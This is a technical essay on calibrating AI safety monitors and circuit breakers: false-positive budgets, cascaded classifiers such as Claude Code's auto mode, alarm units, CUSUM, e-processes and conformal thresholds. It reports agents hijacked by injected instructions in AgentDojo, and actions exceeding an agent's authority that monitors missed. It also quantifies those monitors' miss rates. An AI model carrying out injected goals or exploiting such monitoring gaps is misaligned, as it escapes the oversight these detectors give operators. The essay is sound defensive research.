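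AlignmentCheck, a more sophisticated monitor in the study, had the same problem. It uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second. One detector that read the full text of each session flagged no harmless sessions, but the study attributes this to the templates used to generate the benchmark's data.

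All these detectors examined sessions for an analyst after the sessions had ended. The 19% false-positive rate came from a threshold set to catch a fixed share of attacks, with no limit on false positives.

### Weighing a false trip against a miss

Precision leaves out the cost of a missed anomaly. If a false trip costs c_F and a miss costs c_M, the expected cost per unit is

cost = (1 − π)·FPR·c_F + π·(1 − TPR)·c_M

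Let f₁(s) be the density of score s among anomalous units and f₀(s) its density among healthy ones. The cost is lowest if the detector trips whenever

f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1 − π)/π × c_F/c_M

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among anomalous units than among healthy ones. If the ratio rises steadily with the score, the rule amounts to a single threshold.

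The rule is equivalent to tripping whenever the probability that the unit is anomalous exceeds c_F/(c_F + c_M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false trip, a probability of 0.1% is enough. Low precision alone is therefore not a reason to leave a breaker off. Axelsson called for high precision because human attention is limited. The formula doesn't account for that limit, because c_F is the same for the ten-thousandth false trip of the day as for the first.

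The rule's weakness is that its result depends heavily on quantities operators do not know. The table applies the rule to the previous section's σ = 1 detector, which has an AUROC of 0.95, at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false trips | Likelihood ratio needed to trip | Resulting FPR | Resulting TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 57% |
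| 10,000 | 1 | 12% | 88% |

A tenfold increase in the estimated damage from a miss raises the best FPR from 0.08% to 1.6%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 12%. A tenfold error in the estimated prevalence has the same effect. Few operators know either number to within a factor of ten. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* describes the share of successful hijacks that a security team faces as "small and unknown", and the damage from a miss can range from nothing to a serious breach. The builder of a pure anomaly detector also has no examples of anomalies, and so cannot estimate f₁.

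Operators can, however, measure how healthy units score and work out how many false trips their staff can handle, so they usually set a limit on the FPR and accept the resulting TPR. The right limit still depends on how much worse a miss is than a false trip. For the σ = 1 detector at this prevalence, a 1% FPR is the best choice only if a miss is about 670 times as bad as a false trip. An operator who thinks a miss is much worse than that has a reason to raise the limit.

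### Cascades

A cascade lets an operator keep false trips rare without giving up too many detections. As in OpenAI's layered monitoring, a permissive first stage sends anything suspicious to a stricter second stage. Only the second stage can trip the breaker, so a healthy unit causes a false trip only if both stages flag it:

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂, where FPR₂ is the share of the first stage's false flags that the second stage upholds

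The TPRs multiply in the same way. The cascade can't catch more anomalies than its first stage, so the first stage needs a low threshold.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for both stages of a cascade. Auto mode replaces approval prompts with a classifier that judges the agent's riskier actions before they run. In the first stage, a language model gives a single yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reasons about it before making a final decision.

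| Stage | FPR, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage upheld about 5% of the first stage's false flags and 89% of its correct flags on the real dangerous actions. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

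As with the hijacked agents, the rates depend on the test material. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as the level of risk and how much an action would affect. Among the 160 actions of the type that auto mode sends to its classifier, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. This second-hand account of a small test is weak evidence about the exact rates, but the FPR of 0.4% on employees' everyday work clearly does not carry over to difficult cases.

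Anthropic also uses a cascade in its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version, which had no cascade, raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two outputs. In a month-long trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges were flagged.

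The cascade does not account for the whole drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design with newer training rules and a threshold that gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost, rebuilt older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
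| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that sees both sides of the exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.005 |

Most of the drop in refusals came before the cascade was added to the single classifier. The cascade left refusals almost unchanged and cut compute by a factor of 5.4, though newer models and other efficiency work account for part of that reduction. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe but uses about an eighth as much compute. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but this reflects one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

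### What a refusal rate on unlabelled traffic reveals

The 0.05% is not strictly an FPR. Nobody had sorted the month's traffic into harmless exchanges and attacks, so the figure covers everything that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper says only that it applies to production traffic. The flag rate combines both kinds of trip:

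flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

The first term cannot be negative, so the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π. If at most 1% of the traffic is attacks, a flag rate of 0.05% means an FPR of at most 0.0505%. When attacks are rare, an operator can therefore use the flag rate as an approximate upper limit on the FPR without labelling any traffic.

A flag rate of 0.05% sets no lower limit on the false-positive rate (FPR). If 0.02% of the exchanges were attacks and the system caught 80% of them, about a third of the flags would be correct and the FPR would be 0.034%. If 0.05% were attacks and the system caught them all, every flag would be correct and the FPR would be zero. The flag rate would be the same if every flag were false, so precision can't be calculated from the flag rate alone.

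Companies sometimes infer too much from a flag rate. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included at least one action that auto mode blocked. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with an FPR of 0.4% per action and independent errors, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if no action were dangerous. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocks to find out how many were justified.

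### When more false trips are worth accepting

A very low false-positive rate means more misses, and Anthropic's figures for auto mode suggest how many. With a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about ten more dangerous actions than the full cascade but cause 81,000 more false trips, or about 7,800 for each extra catch. Whether this is too many depends on the damage those ten actions would do. Anthropic says that a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

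Operators can easily set the false-positive budget too low without realizing it, because users complain about false trips while misses may go unnoticed. A detector that almost never trips can therefore seem to work well. Judging whether a detector has improved also requires both its FPR and its miss rate. Anthropic reports that after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. The announcement does not give the FPR before and after the changes, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

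The false-positive budget can be looser when a false trip does little harm and is easy to undo. In the likelihood-ratio rule, dividing the harm of a false trip by ten has the same effect as multiplying the harm of a miss by ten. For the σ = 1 detector, that would justify raising the FPR from 0.08% to 1.6%, which would raise the TPR from 21% to 57%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar compromise for network security, using policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

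Auto mode limits the disruption from a false positive by blocking only a single action. The agent is told that the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way to do the task. According to Anthropic, an FPR of 0.4% would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session, but in auto mode a false positive usually leads to just one retry. A pause that leaves a task waiting overnight for human approval is nearly as disruptive as a halt, so its FPR has to be almost as low.

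A system can also set a separate limit on false positives for each response. Auto mode hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and ends the process if no user is present. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three healthy actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. The true rate is probably much higher, because an agent that keeps trying to finish the same task gives the classifier similar actions to judge.

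## What counts as one false alarm

Claude Code's auto mode has a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. If errors are independent, the same classifier at the same threshold would wrongly block at least one action in about 33% of harmless tasks with a hundred checked actions. A false-positive rate therefore means little without its alarm unit, which is whatever counts as one chance of a false trip, such as a token, a request, a whole task or an hour of running.

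### From one check to a whole task

Suppose a healthy task includes n checks, each with a false-positive rate of p. If the checks are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(any false trip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
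| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the false-positive budget for the whole task is small, each check's rate can be at most about the budget divided by n, the number of checks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this to a monitor that checks every token of a model's answer for invented claims. The answers are about 120 tokens long, so an FPR of 1% per answer requires a rate near one in 10,000 per token. At 1% per token, about 70% of answers with no invented claims would trip the monitor.

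Checks within one task are rarely independent, because a healthy task on an unusual subject can score high at every step. Without any assumption about dependence, Gao gives the limits

p ≤ P(any false trip) ≤ min(1, np)

The lower limit applies when the same tasks trip at every check, and the upper limit when no task has more than one false trip. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate per task can be anything from 5% to 50%. Dividing the budget by n always keeps the rate per task within budget, but it can make the threshold much stricter than necessary. In Itkin's data, the scores of adjacent tokens from one detector had a correlation of 0.94, so the true requirement for that detector is probably looser than one in 10,000.

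The rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose the FPR per check is 0.1%, the checks are independent, and half of the tasks have 10 checks and half have 200. Then 1% of the short tasks trip the breaker, and 18% of the long ones do. The average, 9.6%, is far from the rate for either group, and it rises if users start giving the agent longer tasks.

### Using the highest score of each task

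An operator who sets the threshold on whole tasks doesn't need to know how the scores within a task depend on one another. A breaker trips during a task exactly when the task's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator records the highest score from each healthy calibration task as a single observation. Each task has to run to its end, because halting it early would cut off its later scores. A threshold that 5% of these maxima exceed gives an FPR of 5% per task in the calibration set.

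Suppose the calibration set has 20 healthy tasks with 50 checks each. A threshold set at the top 5% of the 1,000 pooled scores leaves 50 above it. If all 50 come from the same task, only that task trips the breaker, but if every task has at least one of them, all 20 do. A threshold set between the two largest of the 20 tasks' highest scores trips the breaker on one task in either case.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses each task's maximum score in this way for AI agents. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step.

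The method leaves far fewer observations, since it reduces 1,000 scores to 20 maxima. Gao had this problem with ST-WebAgentBench, a set of browser tasks. The test data contained 2,237 scores, one before each browser action, but the calibration data yielded only 23 independent healthy units. That was too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

The right unit for counting false alarms is the one at which a false trip burdens the operator. If a trip ends the task, that unit is the task. If the system automatically retries failed tasks, one user request may involve several attempts, and a false trip on any of them can take up a reviewer's time.

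### Ten attempts at each AgentDojo case

Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to test what happens with retries. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made ten attempts at each case with different random seeds. The monitors scored each attempt just after the agent read the hidden instructions and before its next action, to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

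Gao counted alarms per case rather than per attempt, using the highest score among a case's safe attempts to measure false trips and the highest among its unsafe attempts to measure detection. A case with both kinds of attempt counted towards both rates. The calibration set had 100 cases with safe attempts. In the test set, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

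| Monitor | AUROC | FPR, 5% budget | Unsafe cases caught, 5% budget | FPR, 10% budget | Unsafe cases caught, 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 2 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 2 of 38 | 18.7% | 20 of 38 |
| Joint | 0.799 | 0% | 1 of 38 | 20.0% | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, averaged | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 |

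The last monitor, which Gao had designated as secondary in advance, has the highest AUROC but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget. These two results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases. The result is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, though that would still be useless for a breaker.

At the 10% budget, the other three monitors had false-positive rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks, and taking maxima does not protect against that difference. The false trips were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false trips came from tasks in a simulated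 Slack workspace, where its false-positive rate was 14.3%.

After seeing the results, Gao repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case and new thresholds. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. Extra attempts raise the highest healthy scores and therefore the threshold, which probably explains some of the decline. But the counts are small, the set of cases changes with the number of attempts, and the 10% budget showed no similar decline.

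Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases. The test fell two short, so Gao labels the result "support-insufficient", but two more cases could not have made the monitors succeed at the 5% budget. More importantly, the ten-attempt unit applies only to systems that retry, so these rates do not apply to an agent that runs once. Gao also did not simulate a breaker that halts at the first alarm and prevents the later attempts. The experiment covers only one attack and one layer of one model.

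### Systems that run without a break

A monitor on a machine that never stops has no task to serve as its unit. The operator can instead use the mean time between false trips:

mean time between false trips = time between checks / p

Statisticians call the average number of checks between false alarms the average run length. A detector that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so averaging one false trip a year requires a false-positive rate of about 1.9 per million checks.

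| FPR per check | Mean time between false trips, one check a minute | Chance of a false trip within a day, independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 17 hours | 76% |
| 0.01% | 7 days | 13% |
| 0.001% | 69 days | 1.4% |
| 0.00019% | 1 year | 0.3% |

A machine that averages one false trip a year has a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. For a 95% chance of a year without any, the mean time between false trips has to be about 20 years, which requires a false-positive rate near one in ten million. An operator with 1,000 such machines, each averaging one false trip a year, would have nearly three a day.

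False alarms often come in bursts, because whatever made one healthy reading unusual tends to persist. A breaker that stays open until the burst ends therefore causes fewer separate stoppages than the formula predicts.

Another possible unit is a period of operation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes monitors for long conversations, with thresholds that limit the share of unchanged conversations in which any alarm occurs. Such a limit holds only for conversations of the length used in calibration.

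Limiting false positives to a few per million checks makes a detector miss many more faults. The σ = 1 detector from the earlier examples would need a threshold of 4.62 for one false trip a year, and only 1.1% of anomalous scores exceed that. If a fault persisted and each minute's score were independent, the breaker would take about an hour and a half on average to trip. A persistent fault produces many slightly high scores in that time, and a rule that combines them can trip much sooner.

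### Requiring several flags

The simplest such rule trips the breaker only when at least k of the last n checks raise a flag. If each check raises a flag independently with probability p, the chance that a given window of n checks trips the breaker is

P(trip) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, use this kind of rule in a hardware monitor for an image classifier on a small device. For each image, TERMon compares eight summary numbers, such as the average brightness of the input and the classifier's confidence, with the ranges seen in healthy operation. It raises a flag if any of the eight is out of range. To keep the total rate near 1%, Sateesan and Dushku gave each number a budget of 0.125%, which is the np limit applied within a single check. On 8,000 fresh healthy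 images, the monitor flagged 1.03%.

With a two-of-three rule, that rate gives each window of three images a 0.032% chance of a false alarm. The rate per image is slightly different because the windows overlap. If false flags are independent, a false alarm occurs about every 4,800 images on average, compared with every 97 if a single flag could raise the alarm. At one image a second, that is 80 minutes instead of a minute and a half. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a four-of-six rule would raise the average to 9.2 million images, or about 106 days at the same speed.

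To test detection, they flipped random bits in the classifier's stored weights. Of 18 corrupted versions with 32-bit weights, eight kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their images, as it did for the healthy model. The other ten lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their images. For the hardest of these ten to detect, the two-of-three rule would have at least a 99% chance of tripping within 12 images, and the four-of-six rule would have a 93.6% chance. The four-of-six rule also needs at least four images to trip, whereas a single-flag rule could trip on the first.

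Requiring several flags can make even a weak detector useful against a lasting change. TERMon flagged only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, a type of image the classifier had not learned to recognise. If a camera sent only these photographs, the two-of-three rule would trip after about 36 images on average, assuming independence. But the rule cannot catch a single manipulated image, because one image raises at most one flag.

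All the calculated times assume that flags are independent, but consecutive frames from a real camera resemble one another. If false flags always came in runs of three, the two-of-three rule would prevent no false trips and only delay them by one image. Sateesan and Dushku say operators should test the rule on healthy recordings in their original order. Their evidence on faults is also narrow, since the 18 corrupted versions came from three series of accumulating bit flips in one small network.

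### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A k-of-n rule ignores how far each score was above the threshold. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", uses the size of every score. It dates from 1954 and updates a running total after each check:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[f₁(s_t)/f₀(s_t)])

Here f₁ and f₀ are the densities of anomalous and healthy scores, and the breaker trips when the total reaches a limit h. Healthy scores usually lower the total, but it cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period does not delay the response to a later fault.

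Suppose healthy scores have mean 0, anomalous ones have mean 1, and both are normal with standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a score s is then s − 0.5. Scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.1 give running totals of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.3 and 2.9, with negative totals reset to 0. If the threshold h is 2.5, the breaker trips on the sixth check, although none of the individual scores is unusual for a healthy system.

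When f₁ is unknown, operators commonly add s − c instead of the logarithm, where c is a constant between the mean healthy score and the smallest average score they want to detect. They can then choose h from healthy recordings by treating the highest total in each recording as one observation.

A classical result gives the shortest possible average delay when false trips are rare:

delay ≥ ln(average run length) / D

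D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average evidence each anomalous check adds to the total. CUSUM reaches this limit asymptotically if it uses the correct densities. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that no method can improve on this scaling, even when both distributions are known. Because of the logarithm, making false trips ten times rarer adds only 2.3/D checks to the delay. For the σ = 1 detector, D is 2.7, so at one false trip a year, CUSUM would detect a fault in about five minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the single-check threshold. This again assumes independent scores.

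The monitors in Itkin's experiment were much slower than the theoretical limit. The experiment used 2,700 model answers, 943 of which contained invented claims, and allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. CUSUM on the scores of a recurrent neural network took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the invented claims. A simpler classifier that judged each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. These delays exclude misses; if each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens.

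Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which carries only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. The false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens was also very high for a breaker. Answers were about 120 tokens long, so this rate means roughly one false alarm per healthy answer.

CUSUM counts checks, not clock time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) points out that the time between an AI agent's actions varies by orders of magnitude between deployments. A limit that gives one false trip a month for a slow agent may therefore give several a day for a fast one.

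### Limiting the chance of ever tripping falsely

If CUSUM runs for long enough on ordinary noisy scores, it will eventually trip falsely. An e-process can limit the probability that this ever happens. It is a running number that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. In healthy operation, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the operator decides to stop. When the checks are independent and the densities known, multiplying the likelihood ratios gives an e-process:

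E_t = E_{t−1} × f₁(s_t)/f₀(s_t)

Ville's inequality then states that

P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

A breaker that trips when E_t reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever tripping on a healthy system. This limit holds however often the operator checks E_t (*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, 2026).

The guarantee can make detection very slow. The logarithm of E_t is the same total that CUSUM uses, but without the reset to zero. For the σ = 1 detector, each healthy check lowers this total by 2.7 on average and each anomalous check raises it by 2.7. After 100 healthy checks, a fault would have to last about 100 more checks just to bring E_t back to 1.

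Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, avoid most of this delay by starting a new e-process at every check. They sum these e-processes with weights that total at most 1. Later starts get smaller weights, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the healthy running time. For the σ = 1 detector with known densities, their weights would give a delay of about nine checks after a healthy year, with at most a 1% chance of ever tripping falsely. CUSUM has a shorter delay of five checks, but it has one false trip a year.

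Saha and Ramdas also consider an operator who does not know in advance which score distributions are healthy, so the distribution after a fault might have been the healthy one from the start. A detector that rarely trips on any steady distribution will in some cases never detect a change to a new one, so its average delay is infinite. They therefore give a limit on the delay that holds with high probability, rather than an average delay.

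An operator who can accept occasional false trips can use a less strict guarantee, a minimum average run length (the average number of checks before a false trip). *E-detectors* (2022) describes a version of CUSUM that provides this guarantee without assuming independent scores. For detectors of this kind, the chance of a false trip within the first m checks is at most m divided by the guaranteed run length. If that length is a year of checks, the chance of a false trip in the first week is at most 1.9%.

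The 1/α threshold may be stricter than necessary for tasks with a known maximum length. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the true probability of a false alarm can be well below α, and an operator who commits to a fixed number of checks can use a lower threshold.

The guarantee can fail when the builder has to estimate the densities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimated likelihood ratios from labelled agent runs and tested several rules on HotpotQA questions, with a false-alarm budget of 40%. That is far too high for a breaker, but it shows the differences between the rules clearly. A variant of Ville's threshold had a false-alarm rate of 41%, just over the budget. When they instead set the threshold from the maximum ratio in each healthy run, the rate was 31% and the monitor caught 78% of the failed runs. Using the maxima of the original scores lowered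 the false-alarm rate to 12%, but the monitor caught only 36% of the failed runs. Pooling the evidence therefore helped the monitor catch more failures within the budget, although it required examples of failures.

Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from E-valuator when they compared two versions of it with a single threshold on the raw score, using mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. The threshold caught more harmful outputs than E-valuator on one dataset and fewer on another. When it caught a failure, it did so earlier on average, after about half of the sequence in the mathematics test. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster on problems from the same mathematics dataset, at 5.5 steps against at least 6.8 for the alternatives with a 30% budget. The two teams used different models, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each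 monitor caught, which favours a monitor that catches only the obvious ones.

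## How to set a threshold from healthy data

After choosing an alarm unit and a false-positive budget, an operator calculates the threshold from the calibration set. Each alarm unit contributes one score. If the unit is a whole task, that is the highest score in the task. Below, m is the number of calibration units and α is the false-positive budget.

### The plug-in threshold

The obvious method is to set the threshold so that the share of calibration scores above it matches the budget. With 1,000 units and a budget of 1%, this plug-in threshold is the 10th largest score. Some definitions instead use the 11th largest score, or a point between the two, so that exactly ten scores exceed the threshold.

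This method's threshold is imprecise because the calibration set is only a sample. Another 1,000 healthy units from the same system would have a different 10th largest score, which would give a threshold with a different true FPR. If the calibration set happens to contain few extreme scores, the threshold is too low, and the breaker trips too often until the threshold is changed.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of them healthy. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the healthy examples exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR of 5% or less. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rates measured on five parts of the healthy data, did no better, because it reuses the same scores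 and so adds no information about the tail.

An uncorrected rule can exceed its budget even more often. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, audited systems that answer only when a risk score is low enough and otherwise defer to a person. Their budget limits the share of errors among accepted inputs, not the FPR. With 200 calibration points and an uncorrected threshold, errors exceeded a 5% budget in 49% to 73% of simulated trials, depending on how common errors were. On real recordings of machines, some of them faulty, errors exceeded a 20% budget in up to 68% of random splits.

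The figures above 50% probably come from the search for a threshold. Zhou and Wang's uncorrected rule tries every calibration score and keeps the most permissive one that seems to meet the budget, which favours thresholds where the sample happens to contain few errors. A breaker's threshold doesn't need this search, because the FPR can only fall as the threshold rises. The audit is therefore good evidence that an uncorrected threshold is unreliable, but its exact failure rates don't apply to circuit breakers.

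### How much the true rate varies

If the scores are independent and come from a continuous distribution, the variation follows an exact law. Let F(s) be the share of healthy units that score below s. For each calibration score Sᵢ, Uᵢ = 1 − F(Sᵢ) is the share of healthy units that score higher, and it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a random healthy unit has a 1% chance of scoring in the top 1%.

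A threshold at the r-th largest score has a true FPR equal to the r-th smallest of the m values of U. This is at most u exactly when at least r of the values are at most u. Each value is at most u with probability u, so

P(FPR ≤ u) = Σ C(m, j) uʲ (1 − u)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from r to m

This is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Its mean and variance, which Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, use to choose sample sizes, are

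mean = r/(m + 1)

variance = r(m + 1 − r) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The mean is r/(m + 1) because the m values of U cut the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 pieces with equal average lengths, and r of these pieces lie below the r-th smallest value. The distribution F does not appear in either formula, so the result is the same for a Mahalanobis distance, a probe or any other continuous score.

If the threshold is the 10th largest of 1,000 healthy scores, the FPR averages 1.0% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. It is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets, but it exceeds the 1% budget for 46% of them and exceeds 1.5% for about 7%. With a million healthy requests a day, an FPR of 1.5% means 5,000 more false trips a day than the budget allows. If the threshold were the 11th largest score, the FPR would exceed the budget for 58% of calibration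 sets.

### The certified threshold

A certified threshold leaves a margin for bad luck by using a higher calibration score. The FPR exceeds α exactly when fewer than r calibration scores fall in the top α of the healthy distribution, so

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

The operator chooses a tolerated failure probability δ, such as 5% for 95% confidence, and takes the largest r for which this sum is at most δ. With 1,000 units and a 1% budget, the sum is 2.9% for the fifth largest score and 6.6% for the sixth, so the certified threshold is the fifth largest score.

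The 95% confidence means that if many operators each used the rule on their own calibration set, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose false-positive rate exceeds the budget. It does not mean that one operator stays within the budget on 95% of days.

The rule's caution costs detections, because the fifth largest score has an average FPR of only 0.5%. At that FPR, the σ = 1 detector from the earlier examples catches 40% of anomalies, compared with 50% at the full 1%. The loss is larger for the σ = 0.5 detector, whose TPR falls from 16.5% to 7%, and smaller for the σ = 2 detector, whose TPR falls from 75% to 71%. A larger calibration set reduces the loss:

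| Calibration units | Certified threshold for a 1% budget | Average FPR | TPR of the σ = 1 detector at that FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | largest score | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5th largest | 0.50% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 21st largest | 0.70% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 84th largest | 0.84% | 47% |

In Gao's LASR task, the certified threshold for a 5% budget was the 12th largest of the 372 calibration scores, while the plug-in threshold would be about the 18th. Using the stricter certified threshold lowered the activation monitor's detection by three percentage points. When Gao later moved more data into calibration, detection at the budget still fell short of the target.

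Zhou and Wang's audit shows a much larger loss. In simulations where 10% of inputs were errors and the budget was also 10%, the uncorrected rule accepted 98% of inputs and exceeded the budget in 9% of trials. An exact certified rule never exceeded it but accepted only 55% of inputs. Part of that loss comes from a correction for trying 200 thresholds. A breaker's operator can avoid this correction because m, α and δ determine the rank before anyone looks at the scores. But an operator who compares several detectors on the same calibration set and keeps the best one needs a correction.

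The certified rule caps the FPR but can leave it far below the budget, and an overly strict threshold misses anomalies. Umsonst and colleagues instead calculate how many samples are needed to keep the FPR close to its target on both sides. Their most efficient formula requires 2,180 independent scores to put the FPR between 4% and 6% with 95% probability. Guaranteeing only that the FPR is at most 5%, with the same probability, requires 59 scores.

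### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares each new unit with the calibration set. For a new score s, it is

p(s) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (m + 1)

The breaker trips when p(s) is at most α. If three of 1,000 calibration scores are at or above s, the p-value is 4/1,001, or 0.4%, and a breaker with a 1% budget trips. That breaker trips whenever at most nine calibration scores are at or above s, so its threshold is the 10th largest calibration score.

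The added 1s account for the new unit. If it is healthy, it is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks in the combined ranking, so with m = 1,000 its probability of being in the top ten is 10/1,001. The correction also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite sample could justify. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a breaker with a 1% false-positive limit can't trip with fewer than 99 calibration units.

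*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents software that computes these p-values for existing detectors. By default, the software selects alarms from a batch of units and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an analyst who reviews a day's records together. But a breaker has to decide on each unit as it arrives, and the versions of the method for streaming data are more conservative.

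### Two guarantees with different assumptions

The p-value of a healthy unit is at most α with probability at most α. This probability is over the random choice of both the calibration set and the new unit, so the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With a budget of 1%, it would still hold if half of all operators had an FPR of 0.5% and the other half had 1.5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this gives little assurance to a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and relies on it from then on. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that conformal false-alarm guarantees in their field usually hold only on average.

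The average guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. A guarantee for the specific calibration set used requires the stronger condition that the scores are independent draws from one distribution and that the new units come from the same distribution.

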